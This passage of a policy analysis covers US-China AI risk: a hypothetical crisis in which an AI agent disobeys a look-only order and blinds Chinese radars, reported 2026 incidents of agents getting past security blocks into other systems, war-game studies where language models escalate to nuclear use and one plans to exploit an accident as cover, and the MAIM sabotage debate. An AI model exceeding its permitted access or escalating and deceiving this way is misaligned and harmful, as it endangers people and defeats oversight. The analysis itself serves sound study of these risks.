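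The risk is greater where nuclear and conventional forces mix. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, and Kristensen and Korda believe that China increased its number of launchers in 2025. If American drones destroyed several launchers to protect a carrier, Chinese commanders could see the start of an attack on their nuclear force, even if the drones' programmers had only conventional missiles in mind.

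The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that AI agents can go beyond their orders, but weaker evidence that a military accident would escalate, since the attack on Hugging Face did not involve weapons or an enemy. Autonomous forces could even make some incidents less dangerous, because a leader may find it easier to overlook the loss of a drone than the death of a pilot. For the same reason, though, leaders might take more risks with drones.

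### Fear of a coming shift in power

A government may also consider war because AI could later weaken its military position. If Chinese leaders thought they had a 50 percent chance of winning a war over Taiwan now but only 20 percent in five years, they would have a reason to fight sooner. That reason would be much stronger if they expected a war anyway, or believed an American lead would become decisive. American leaders could reason the same way about Taiwan if they expected China to pull ahead.

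This mechanism mostly affects arms-race stability, because building more weapons is a much safer response to expected decline than starting a war. During a crisis, however, it gives leaders another reason to fight now. The evidence for this is speculative. Leaders would have to be confident about a future balance that experts cannot measure well even today, and retaliation for attacking a nuclear power could destroy their own country long before any AI system could. States could also try to sabotage a rival's AI projects without going to war.

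### A crisis over Taiwan

An invented crisis shows how several of these mechanisms could work together. Chinese ships are blockading Taiwan, and an American carrier group is approaching. Weeks earlier, a US intelligence contractor told an AI agent to map Chinese military networks without changing anything. At 2:00 a.m. in Beijing, the agent shuts down a server that is blocking its way. The server carries data from early-warning radars, so a third of China's warning screens go dark.

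By 2.03, Chinese officers have thought of three explanations: a technical fault, a hacker with no link to Washington, or the first stage of an American attack. An investigation would take days, but a missile from the United States would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive in less than 15.

The officers do not have to be sure of an attack before they take precautions. Suppose that moving mobile missiles out of their garages does 1 unit of harm if no attack is coming, but prevents 15 units of harm if one is. The move is worthwhile if they think the chance of an attack is above about 6 percent. At 2.08 they order the move, and crews begin to fit warheads.

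American satellites detect the movement, and an AI program calculates that China is probably preparing a launch. The program was trained on past exercises, in which China never fitted so many warheads at once. American commanders don't know about the agent, so they see only an unexplained Chinese move towards nuclear readiness. They make much the same calculation and put bombers in the air. The Chinese officers' screens are still dark, and they now think an attack is more likely.

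At 2.15 Chinese officials ask whether the United States has attacked their network. An American official truthfully replies that nobody ordered an attack, but the Chinese side cannot check this, and a real attacker would say the same. Even with a good crisis line, the official cannot explain the failure, because neither government has connected it with the agent. OpenAI took a week to make that kind of connection after the attack on Hugging Face.

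Neither side has to launch when it detects a possible attack. Suppose that a mistaken launch would do China 100 units of harm, while launching before a real attack landed would prevent 20. Chinese leaders should then launch only if they are more than 83 percent sure that the attack is real. If most of their weapons would survive an attack, launching early might prevent only 2 units of harm, and they would need to be more than 98 percent sure. Hiding weapons so that they survive therefore gives leaders a reason to wait, but cheaper precautions can still make each side more afraid of the other.

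The whole sequence is much less likely than any one of its steps. The agent would have to reach a sensitive network and disobey its instructions, and its owners would have to miss what it had done, all during a military confrontation. But these conditions are not independent, since governments would probably use more agents against each other's networks during a confrontation.

### Language models as leaders

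Rivera and colleagues also made language models play national leaders. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled eight fictional countries. On each of 14 simulated days, the copies chose among 27 actions, from disarmament to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios and did not tell the models that the world was simulated.

"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" scored the actions of language models that ran countries in a simulation, giving peaceful actions −2 and nuclear attacks 60. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in about 0.2 percent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7 percent, once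 giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it." Military capacity rose with every model in every scenario, even though the models could choose to disarm.

Lamparth and colleagues gave their Taiwan game to three models as well as to human experts. In the second part, the AI weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia, and the players had to choose a response. Over the whole game, GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models were worse substitutes for the experts. The models also behaved much the same whether the researchers told them to simulate pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", which is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting what a particular leader will do.

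The most detailed experiment is a newer one, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could be quite different. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

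At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat of a strategic strike or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

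The last column is misleading on its own. Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 14 percent is two cases. In both, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and an accident raised it to all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Against other models, it won none of the open-ended games and 75 percent of those with a time limit. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot separate the effect of the time limit from that of the scenario.

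After a nuclear threat or attack, opponents reduced their aggression only 25 percent of the time. No model made a concession, although eight of the options allowed one. The models also tried to exploit accidents. In one game, Claude noted that its opponent did not know an escalation was accidental, and that this could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne found models arguing for action before the balance shifted. But some of the instructions included the line "this opportunity may not come again", so the models may have been following that hint rather than responding to the coming shift in power.

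None of these games predicts what Washington or Beijing would do. The models have no families or cities to lose, and no ministers, generals or allies who might object. Payne's game rewards victory and gives its fictional leaders scripted personalities, one of which favours risk. The models were also trained on a great deal of writing about Cold War strategy, which Payne suggests may lead them to treat limited nuclear use as more normal than people do. Rivera and colleagues note that humans in comparable games usually act more cautiously. All the models tested are older than the best ones available in late 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

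The results are more relevant to AI advisers. Rivera and colleagues cite a report that the US military was testing five language models for planning in 2023. An adviser that is cautious in ordinary tests but recommends nuclear use when a deadline approaches would be dangerous, because real crises have deadlines. Armed forces that want an AI adviser should at least test it under time pressure and with false information.

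### How AI could make war less likely

People can make terrible mistakes without AI. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. A program that compared the satellite's data with data from other sensors might have found the error without depending on one man's judgement. But an officer who had seen such a program run for ten years without a mistake might have been less willing to doubt it.

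AI could also help governments check facts. Image analysis used to find missile trucks could also show that most of them are still in their garages, which would reassure a government that feared an attack. In the Taiwan example, monitoring software that recorded every action of the American agent could have shown officials what caused the blackout within minutes. Software might also detect a forged video of a president announcing a strike, although forgers will also have AI to help them avoid detection.

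These benefits do not require AI to recommend a launch. A state can use AI to filter false alarms while keeping its missiles hidden enough that nobody has to respond before the facts are clear. Qi notes that the use of AI at many points in the systems that inform leaders is a harder problem, because a person can control the final decision and still depend on software for everything they know about the attack. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, states generally agree that humans should control nuclear decisions but have no common definition of what that control requires.

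## Could threats of sabotage replace an agreement?

A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence first could try to sabotage the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if the United States and China both expected such sabotage, neither would dare to seek sole control of superintelligence. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Critics mostly accept that rivals would have reason to interfere, but doubt that the threat would stop a determined government and fear that a strike could start a war. MAIM makes more sense as a reason to negotiate an agreement than as a substitute for one.

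### The proposal

"Superintelligence Strategy", first published in March 2025, is a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It argues that states have a reason to disable a rival's project to build superintelligence before it is complete. If the rival loses control of its system, every country is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the rest. A government that expects sabotage therefore has less reason to start such a project.

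They think the most likely route to sole control is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without humans. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. At that speed, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of ordinary progress.

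Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

1. Espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages or breaking into its employees' phones.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

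They expect that states could usually stop at cyberattacks. Large training runs often go wrong anyway, which makes covert sabotage easy to disguise.

Several measures are supposed to keep the escalation ladder stable. The two governments would explain to each other in advance how they would respond to dangerous projects, so that neither mistook an attack on a training run for the start of a war. They would build data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, and allow inspections to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. They would also agree not to shield their projects from attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that shielding would work soon anyway, because a large underground data centre could take three to five times as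 long to build as a normal one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

### The nuclear comparison

The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. The two kinds of deterrence differ in important ways.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's country in return | To disable a project before it succeeds |
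| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack, which is usually unmistakable | A project that seems close to giving its owner sole control |
| Why the rival might believe the threat | Some weapons would survive and do terrible damage | Spies and hackers may have access, and the threatened state fears domination |
| Whether the target can recover | Hardly, after a large attack | Often, by restoring saved work or moving to other data centres |

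*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) adds that a nuclear state knows who attacked it and can be confident that its own weapons will survive, but that states have no such certainty with AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They argue that a state would disable a project because the project is dangerous, and that a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it.

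This answers part of the objection but creates a harder task, because a state that relies on MAIM has to act on a forecast, whereas a nuclear state can wait for an attack before it responds.

### Seeing the danger in time

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three of them concern the red line, the point at which a state would act. A rival must be unable to reach the feared outcome without crossing the line, other states must be able to see it cross, and everyone must understand where the line is. MIRI thinks a ban on fully automated AI research meets these conditions poorly. AI takes over research gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. A model can also become more capable after training, when its developer gives it better tools.

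Developers in 2026 already use their new models to help with AI research, which supports this objection. If the automation of research is a matter of degree, a foreign spy agency would have to judge when human researchers no longer mattered to the work. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether people or AI models are designing the next model.

Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could make sabotage harder by spreading their work over many sites or hiding it. Hendrycks and Khoja report that another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, worries that poor visibility and sudden advances would catch governments off guard.

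Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work without an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. David Abecassis, whose objections they discuss, thinks it could take only days or weeks.

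The comparison with infrastructure is only partly convincing. A national blackout is obvious to everyone, even if its cause is not, whereas the work of an automated laboratory is hidden. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need the information from inspections to know when to make the threat. Espionage may provide enough information without inspections while laboratories are poorly protected and frontier data centres are few.

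That advantage could disappear as security improves. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protecting AI laboratories against well-financed terrorists, but not with security that could stop the best state hackers. A mutual threat of sabotage requires each side to remain vulnerable to the other. Anthropic's efforts to protect its weights from state hackers therefore make theft less likely but MAIM harder to maintain.

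### Whether sabotage would work

MIRI expects most sabotage to delay a project without ending it. Developers monitor training closely and can return to a copy saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept building, but more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample, and players risk nothing when they order an attack.

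Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. If a project has a 40 percent chance of surviving every attack, continuing gives the state a 40 percent chance of success, while stopping gives it none. The threat therefore deters only if a failed attempt would leave the state worse off than stopping, for example because it wasted money or was punished. MIRI warns that adding punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, would make escalation much more likely.

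Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival refuses to stop. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It might also choose a less dangerous method if other states threatened the most dangerous one. Both effects are plausible. They also claim that a rival which protects its project and refuses to negotiate confirms its hostile intentions. This is much less convincing, because a government that merely feared sabotage would protect its project too. Treating protection as proof of aggression makes a security dilemma worse.

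### How a strike could start a war

A state that attacks also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If American officials expected this, they would treat a Chinese threat of sabotage as a bluff. Training a large model is also a normal business activity today, while firing missiles at a data centre would look like an act of war.

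Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. A closer case is the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as Hendrycks and colleagues note. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. This case shows that leaders can decide against a strike even when they intensely fear a rival's project.

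Covert sabotage is a poor way to send a warning, even though it seems safer. A state that mistakes spoiled training data for an ordinary fault does not learn that it has crossed a line. It may also retaliate for an attack that never happened if one of its systems fails on its own. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation overconfident because it did not know that a secret cyberattack had damaged its systems.

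Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A frightened government could indeed attack a rival's project without MAIM, and agreed rules might make that attack smaller and easier to understand. But their proposal also encourages states to prepare more cyberattacks, including against power plants. An engineer who finds hostile software in a power plant cannot easily tell whether its target is a data centre or the nearby city.

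### A 30 percent chance

Suppose a state estimates a 30 percent chance that its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage within a year. The true chance could be half or double that, from 15 to 60 percent. Suppose also that the rival's success would do the state 100 units of harm and that a strike would certainly prevent it. The strike would carry its own expected harm, mainly from the risk of retaliation and war.

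At 30 percent, the expected harm from waiting is 30 units. The state therefore strikes if it thinks the harm from striking would be 25 units and waits if it thinks that harm would be 40. The table shows how each decision turns out if the true chance is different.

| True chance | Expected harm from waiting | Strike costs 25, so the state strikes | Strike costs 40, so the state waits |
|---|---|---|---|
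| 15% | 15 | Needless strike | Right to wait |
| 30% | 30 | Right to strike | Right to wait |
| 60% | 60 | Right to strike | Missed strike |

A state can make either mistake under the same rule if it misjudges the chance. If a strike means a loss of 35 units, the state should attack when the chance is above 35 percent. It will attack needlessly if the true chance is 20 percent and it estimates 40, and wait too long if the true chance is 60 percent and it estimates 30.

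Even if a state correctly estimates that a rival's project has a 30 percent chance of producing a decisive advantage that year, seven out of ten strikes on such projects will hit ones that would not have produced it. Nobody could tell afterwards which seven, because the strikes would have ended the projects.

Unreliable sabotage makes missed strikes more likely. If an attack that costs 25 units works only half the time, the state should wait unless it believes the danger is above 50 percent. But a minor operation that costs 2 units and has a 20 percent chance of success is worthwhile whenever the danger is above 10 percent, which covers the whole range from 15 to 60 percent. Two rivals might therefore sabotage each other constantly without deterring each other, much as in MIRI's exercises.

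Better information would help. If inspections reduced the possible error to a factor of 1.2, the true chance would lie between 25 and 36 percent. A strike that did 25 units of harm would then always prevent at least as much expected harm as it caused, and waiting would always be right if a strike did 40. But the state whose strike would do only 25 units of harm would still attack. To remove that state's reason to attack, the rival would have to bring the danger below 25 percent, probably by accepting limits on its project.

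### Description, policy or bargaining position

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" between the AI powers. AI projects are vulnerable, and governments have reasons to spy on them. But deterrence also requires leaders to believe that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage, and American officials often talk as if they don't believe this. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

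China's minister of state security warned that month that American models could endanger Chinese infrastructure. MAIM depends partly on such fear, but warning of a danger is far from threatening to disable the models. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from IAPS, the think tank where Wildeford and Delaney worked on AI policy, gives the first premise of the MAIM argument a probability of about 70 percent. Its author expects Chinese leaders to understand AI's implications better in the coming years, but thinks they may still find a decisive advantage too speculative to take seriously.

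The danger may be smaller than MAIM assumes. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If he is right, a state could tolerate a rival's lead rather than risk a war to prevent it.

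MIRI asked in 2025 why threats and sabotage, beyond export controls, were not already visible. One possible answer is that neither government yet believes its rival is close enough to superintelligence to justify them. Sabotage may also be happening in secret.

MAIM is a policy proposal as well as a prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks, and compare their work to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence, but they recommend that states improve their ability to sabotage AI projects. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund said in a statement that policymakers "must put this strategy into action".

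Other proposals try to avoid the weaknesses of sabotage threats. MIRI would put the red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to see than automated research. This would also delay some of AI's benefits, which MIRI accepts more readily than most because it wants to halt work on superintelligence. RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, which is nearly the opposite of keeping it vulnerable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience makes an attack less tempting, but it also removes a means of stopping a reckless project.

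Threats of sabotage could still push governments to negotiate. A state that fears an attack on its data centres has a reason to let inspectors verify that the centres are harmless, and its rival has a reason to accept inspections instead of risking war. Domestic politics may make negotiation harder. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an American president who negotiated under such a threat could seem to be giving in to blackmail.

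Sabotage could also help to enforce an agreement. In 2023 MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a moratorium on frontier AI in which participating countries would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. An attack would still be extremely dangerous, but everyone would know which limit the target had broken.

The more stable versions of MAIM already depend on agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja want talks about red lines, restraint in protecting projects, and verification. Without these, each government has to guess what its rival is building and how that rival would respond to an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. Limits that the other side can check might make that promise believable, but a threat of sabotage does not.

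## What have the two governments agreed so far?

The United States and China have not publicly agreed on a red line for AI or any limit on what either may build. Since 2023 they have joined some broad international declarations, held a round of official talks in Geneva and affirmed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 they added a dialogue and promised a channel for AI incidents. Bessent says they also agreed at a November meeting to keep humans involved in major military action, but the Chinese account of the meeting does not include this.

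### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023, at the first global AI Safety Summit, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warns that the most capable models have the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and it lists problems of control among the causes. It asks for little beyond working together to understand these risks, but by signing it the two governments accepted the same description of the danger, which they have rarely done in writing since.

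Two weeks later Biden and Xi agreed in California to open government talks on AI. The only round under Biden took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster CCTV, says the talks covered the technology's risks and global governance. The two sides issued no joint statement. American officials said afterwards that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI industry.

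Biden and Xi made the most precise commitment when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House reported that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese government reported the same. Both governments also reported that the leaders wanted to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The two leaders could evidently agree on human control even though China had broken off talks on nuclear risks four months earlier.

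The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that warns a president of an attack or recommends targets. The promise also required little of either government, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to give the order. Biden had only two months left in office, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted at the time that nobody knew how policy towards China would change under Trump.

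### Declarations on military AI

Both countries have become less willing to sign international texts on military AI. In February 2023, at the first summit on responsible military AI, held in The Hague, the United States and China both supported a short "call to action". The United States also launched its own political declaration, which China did not join. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not.

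Neither the United States nor China signed at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

A government that refuses to sign a text may still agree with parts of it. Washington had backed a similar document 17 months earlier, under a president who was more in favor of such agreements. China accepted the vaguest of the three texts and declined the more detailed ones. Still, the two strongest military AI powers are now outside the main international process on military AI, so any commitment between them has to come from their own meetings.

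### Beijing, May 2026

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two leaders discussed AI but did not set up anything formal. Bessent said they had agreed to talks between the governments. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed this four days after the visit ended, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. In the English version of his statement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the leaders "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue". Guo gave no date or agenda.

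The misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs was at least an obvious subject for talks, since South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments worried about it. An expert quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance* also suggested that the two countries compare what they have learned about how AI affects society, including jobs for young people.

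Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) set a demanding test for the visit. It asked whether the two countries could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation, and whether later meetings between the presidents would confirm and extend any progress. The two governments achieved the procedural breakthrough in May. They met the second part of the test in September, when the leaders returned to AI and added to what they had agreed.

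### Washington, September 2026

According to the Chinese account summarised in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump at the White House that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times, announced the SI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange "by November 2026". It also announced that the two countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

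The two accounts agree on both of these points, apart from the name of the technology. CBS News reports that the Chinese foreign ministry added a third point, that the two sides would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and crisis prevention between their armed forces. The Chinese statement was a page long and gave few details. The memorandum could matter a great deal for AI, though AI is not its subject. If an American drone fired on a Chinese ship because of a software fault, the first urgent conversation would probably be between the two militaries.

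Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability outlast the leaders' personal relationship. That is a fair reading of what they announced, but no one can tell whether an institution is durable until it has done some work.

It is unclear whether the incident channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in early October that, as far as he understood, it had begun to operate. But on 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two governments were expected to settle its details in the coming days. Both could be right if officials have exchanged telephone numbers but have not yet agreed when to use them.

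The Moscow–Washington hotline, which several people have compared to the channel, began with much more agreed in writing. According to CCTV, American and Soviet representatives signed a memorandum in Geneva in June 1963, and the line was working by August. The memorandum specified the route of the cable, which carried a telegraph link despite the popular name "red telephone". The two governments had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the year before, which no doubt made an agreement more urgent.

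### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua reports that Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua records no reply from Trump about AI. It says "the two sides agreed" only to draw up the action plan for their relationship.

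The White House had not published its own account when The Straits Times reported on the meeting, so the American version comes mainly from what Trump and Bessent told journalists.

Trump told NBC that day that both leaders thought it would be good to have at least some minimum limits on AI, but when asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions (HK01, *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*, 2026). This was friendlier than his speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

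Bessent went much further on 20 November, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. He called this very important and said that competition between the two countries would not affect it.

The Chinese account neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent. Xi's statement that AI must always remain under human control presumably covers armed forces, but it applies equally to chatbots and power stations. VOA found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The leaders may have agreed on it aloud and left it out of the text, or Xi may have said something general that Bessent took as a promise about weapons. Bessent also had a reason to make the result sound substantial, since officials had said in advance that the trip would not produce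 trade agreements.

The omission is more noticeable beside a joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued the same day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints it in full, and the White House also published it. In the declaration's last point, the three leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used in 1985, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI, although a sentence on human control over nuclear use would have fitted there easily. Russia would also have had to accept that sentence, so we cannot infer much from its absence about what Xi said to Trump.

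The promised nuclear dialogue may also be modest. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) welcomes the declaration but calls three-way negotiations "neither fair nor realistic" at this stage because China's arsenal is so much smaller. Beijing seems to be leaving room only for talks about nuclear risks, which can proceed without negotiations over the number of weapons.

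#### What "involved" would mean

Even if Xi agreed to exactly what Bessent described, it is hard to say what the two armed forces would have to do differently, because Bessent gave more than one version in the same interview. His first version covered "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

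The difference is large. Both navies have guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. The first version could forbid an AI system from doing this, but the others would allow it unless somebody decided that shooting down a missile was a major action. The last version covers only the launch of an operation, so a general could start an air campaign and then let software choose every target.

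The word "involved" is just as vague. If a program proposes 40 targets and an officer has one minute to approve the list, a human is involved for an average of 1.5 seconds per target. CCTV recounts a case, reported by CNN in September, in which an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. The military had begun preparing to intercept the ship when an officer looked at the report again and found that AI had helped to write it. The analyst had been involved from the beginning, but the military avoided the mistake because a second person had time to question the analyst's work.

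Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the armed forces need clear limits on which decisions stay with people, or commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their enemies. Hegseth's "speed wins" memo sets the same aim for the American side. Neither government has said it will change its military AI plans because of what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen.

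### How firm the commitments are

The table compares the commitments on four questions. A text is binding if ignoring it would break international law, and specific if an official could use it to work out what to do. The last column shows whether outsiders could tell if the two governments were keeping their word.

| Commitment | Written? | Binding? | Specific? | Checkable from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
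| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes, in a joint text | No | No | No |
| Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | Yes, in both accounts | No | Yes, for one decision | No |
| SI Dialogue, September 2026 | Yes, in both accounts | No | Partly, with a deadline but no agenda | Yes, if the governments announce meetings |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Yes, in both accounts | No | No | Hardly, since alerts may stay secret |
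| Memorandum on military crises | Promised in the Chinese account | Probably not | Unknown before publication | Partly, once signed |
| Action plan for the relationship, November 2026 | Promised in the Chinese account | No | No | Yes, if published |
| Humans in major military action, November 2026 | No, only in Bessent's words | No | Partly | No |
| Three-way dialogue on nuclear risks, November 2026 | Yes, in a joint text | No | No | Partly |

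None of the agreements is binding, but governments often keep political promises that suit them, and even a treaty can collapse once it no longer serves their interests. For the channel, precision probably matters more than legal force, because an official who receives a strange report overnight is more likely to pass it on if a written procedure requires it.

The commitments that outsiders can check are mostly promises to meet or to write something. The promises about weapons are the hardest to check, because they concern command systems that both countries keep secret. The Lima statement is narrow but appears in both governments' accounts, while Bessent's broader claim rests on an interview he gave.

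### What the texts leave out

Nobody has published a threshold for an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote after the September summit that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A case from last June shows why setting a threshold is difficult. According to CCTV, an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian medical data got past a security block, entered the data portal of a government health institute, took internal files and tried to write to the server. Because the company was American, the victim was Australian and China had no part in it, Washington might see no reason to tell Beijing about such an event. But Chinese officials might want to know at once, since the next agent to do this could enter a Chinese hospital's systems.

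Neither government has named the office that will send and receive the alerts. Berkowitz reports that Bessent worked on the channel with Chinese officials before the summit, but the Treasury is not the obvious office to contact about an attack on a military network. China's foreign ministry has made most of the public statements, but it does not run the country's AI companies or cyber defences.

The texts also do not specify what a government must share. A warning could name the model and describe how it behaved, or it could report only that an incident had occurred. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that he was "not looking to open it up", which gives some indication of his preference. American officials may well share less detail as a result, even if that makes a warning less useful.

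The agreements place no limits on AI development, such as restrictions on the size of a training run, the release of open-weight models or the use of AI to design better AI. Trump's "minimum" limits might eventually become such a restriction, but by his own account they have no content so far.

#### Chips stay outside

The published descriptions of the SI Dialogue mention risks and benefits but not chips. In May, the expert quoted by Asharq Al-Awsat had recommended discussing chip exports in separate meetings, arguing that this might improve the atmosphere. Keeping the subjects separate lets officials discuss a runaway AI agent without first settling a trade dispute. In Geneva in 2024, by contrast, the Chinese delegation used part of a safety meeting to object to American restrictions.

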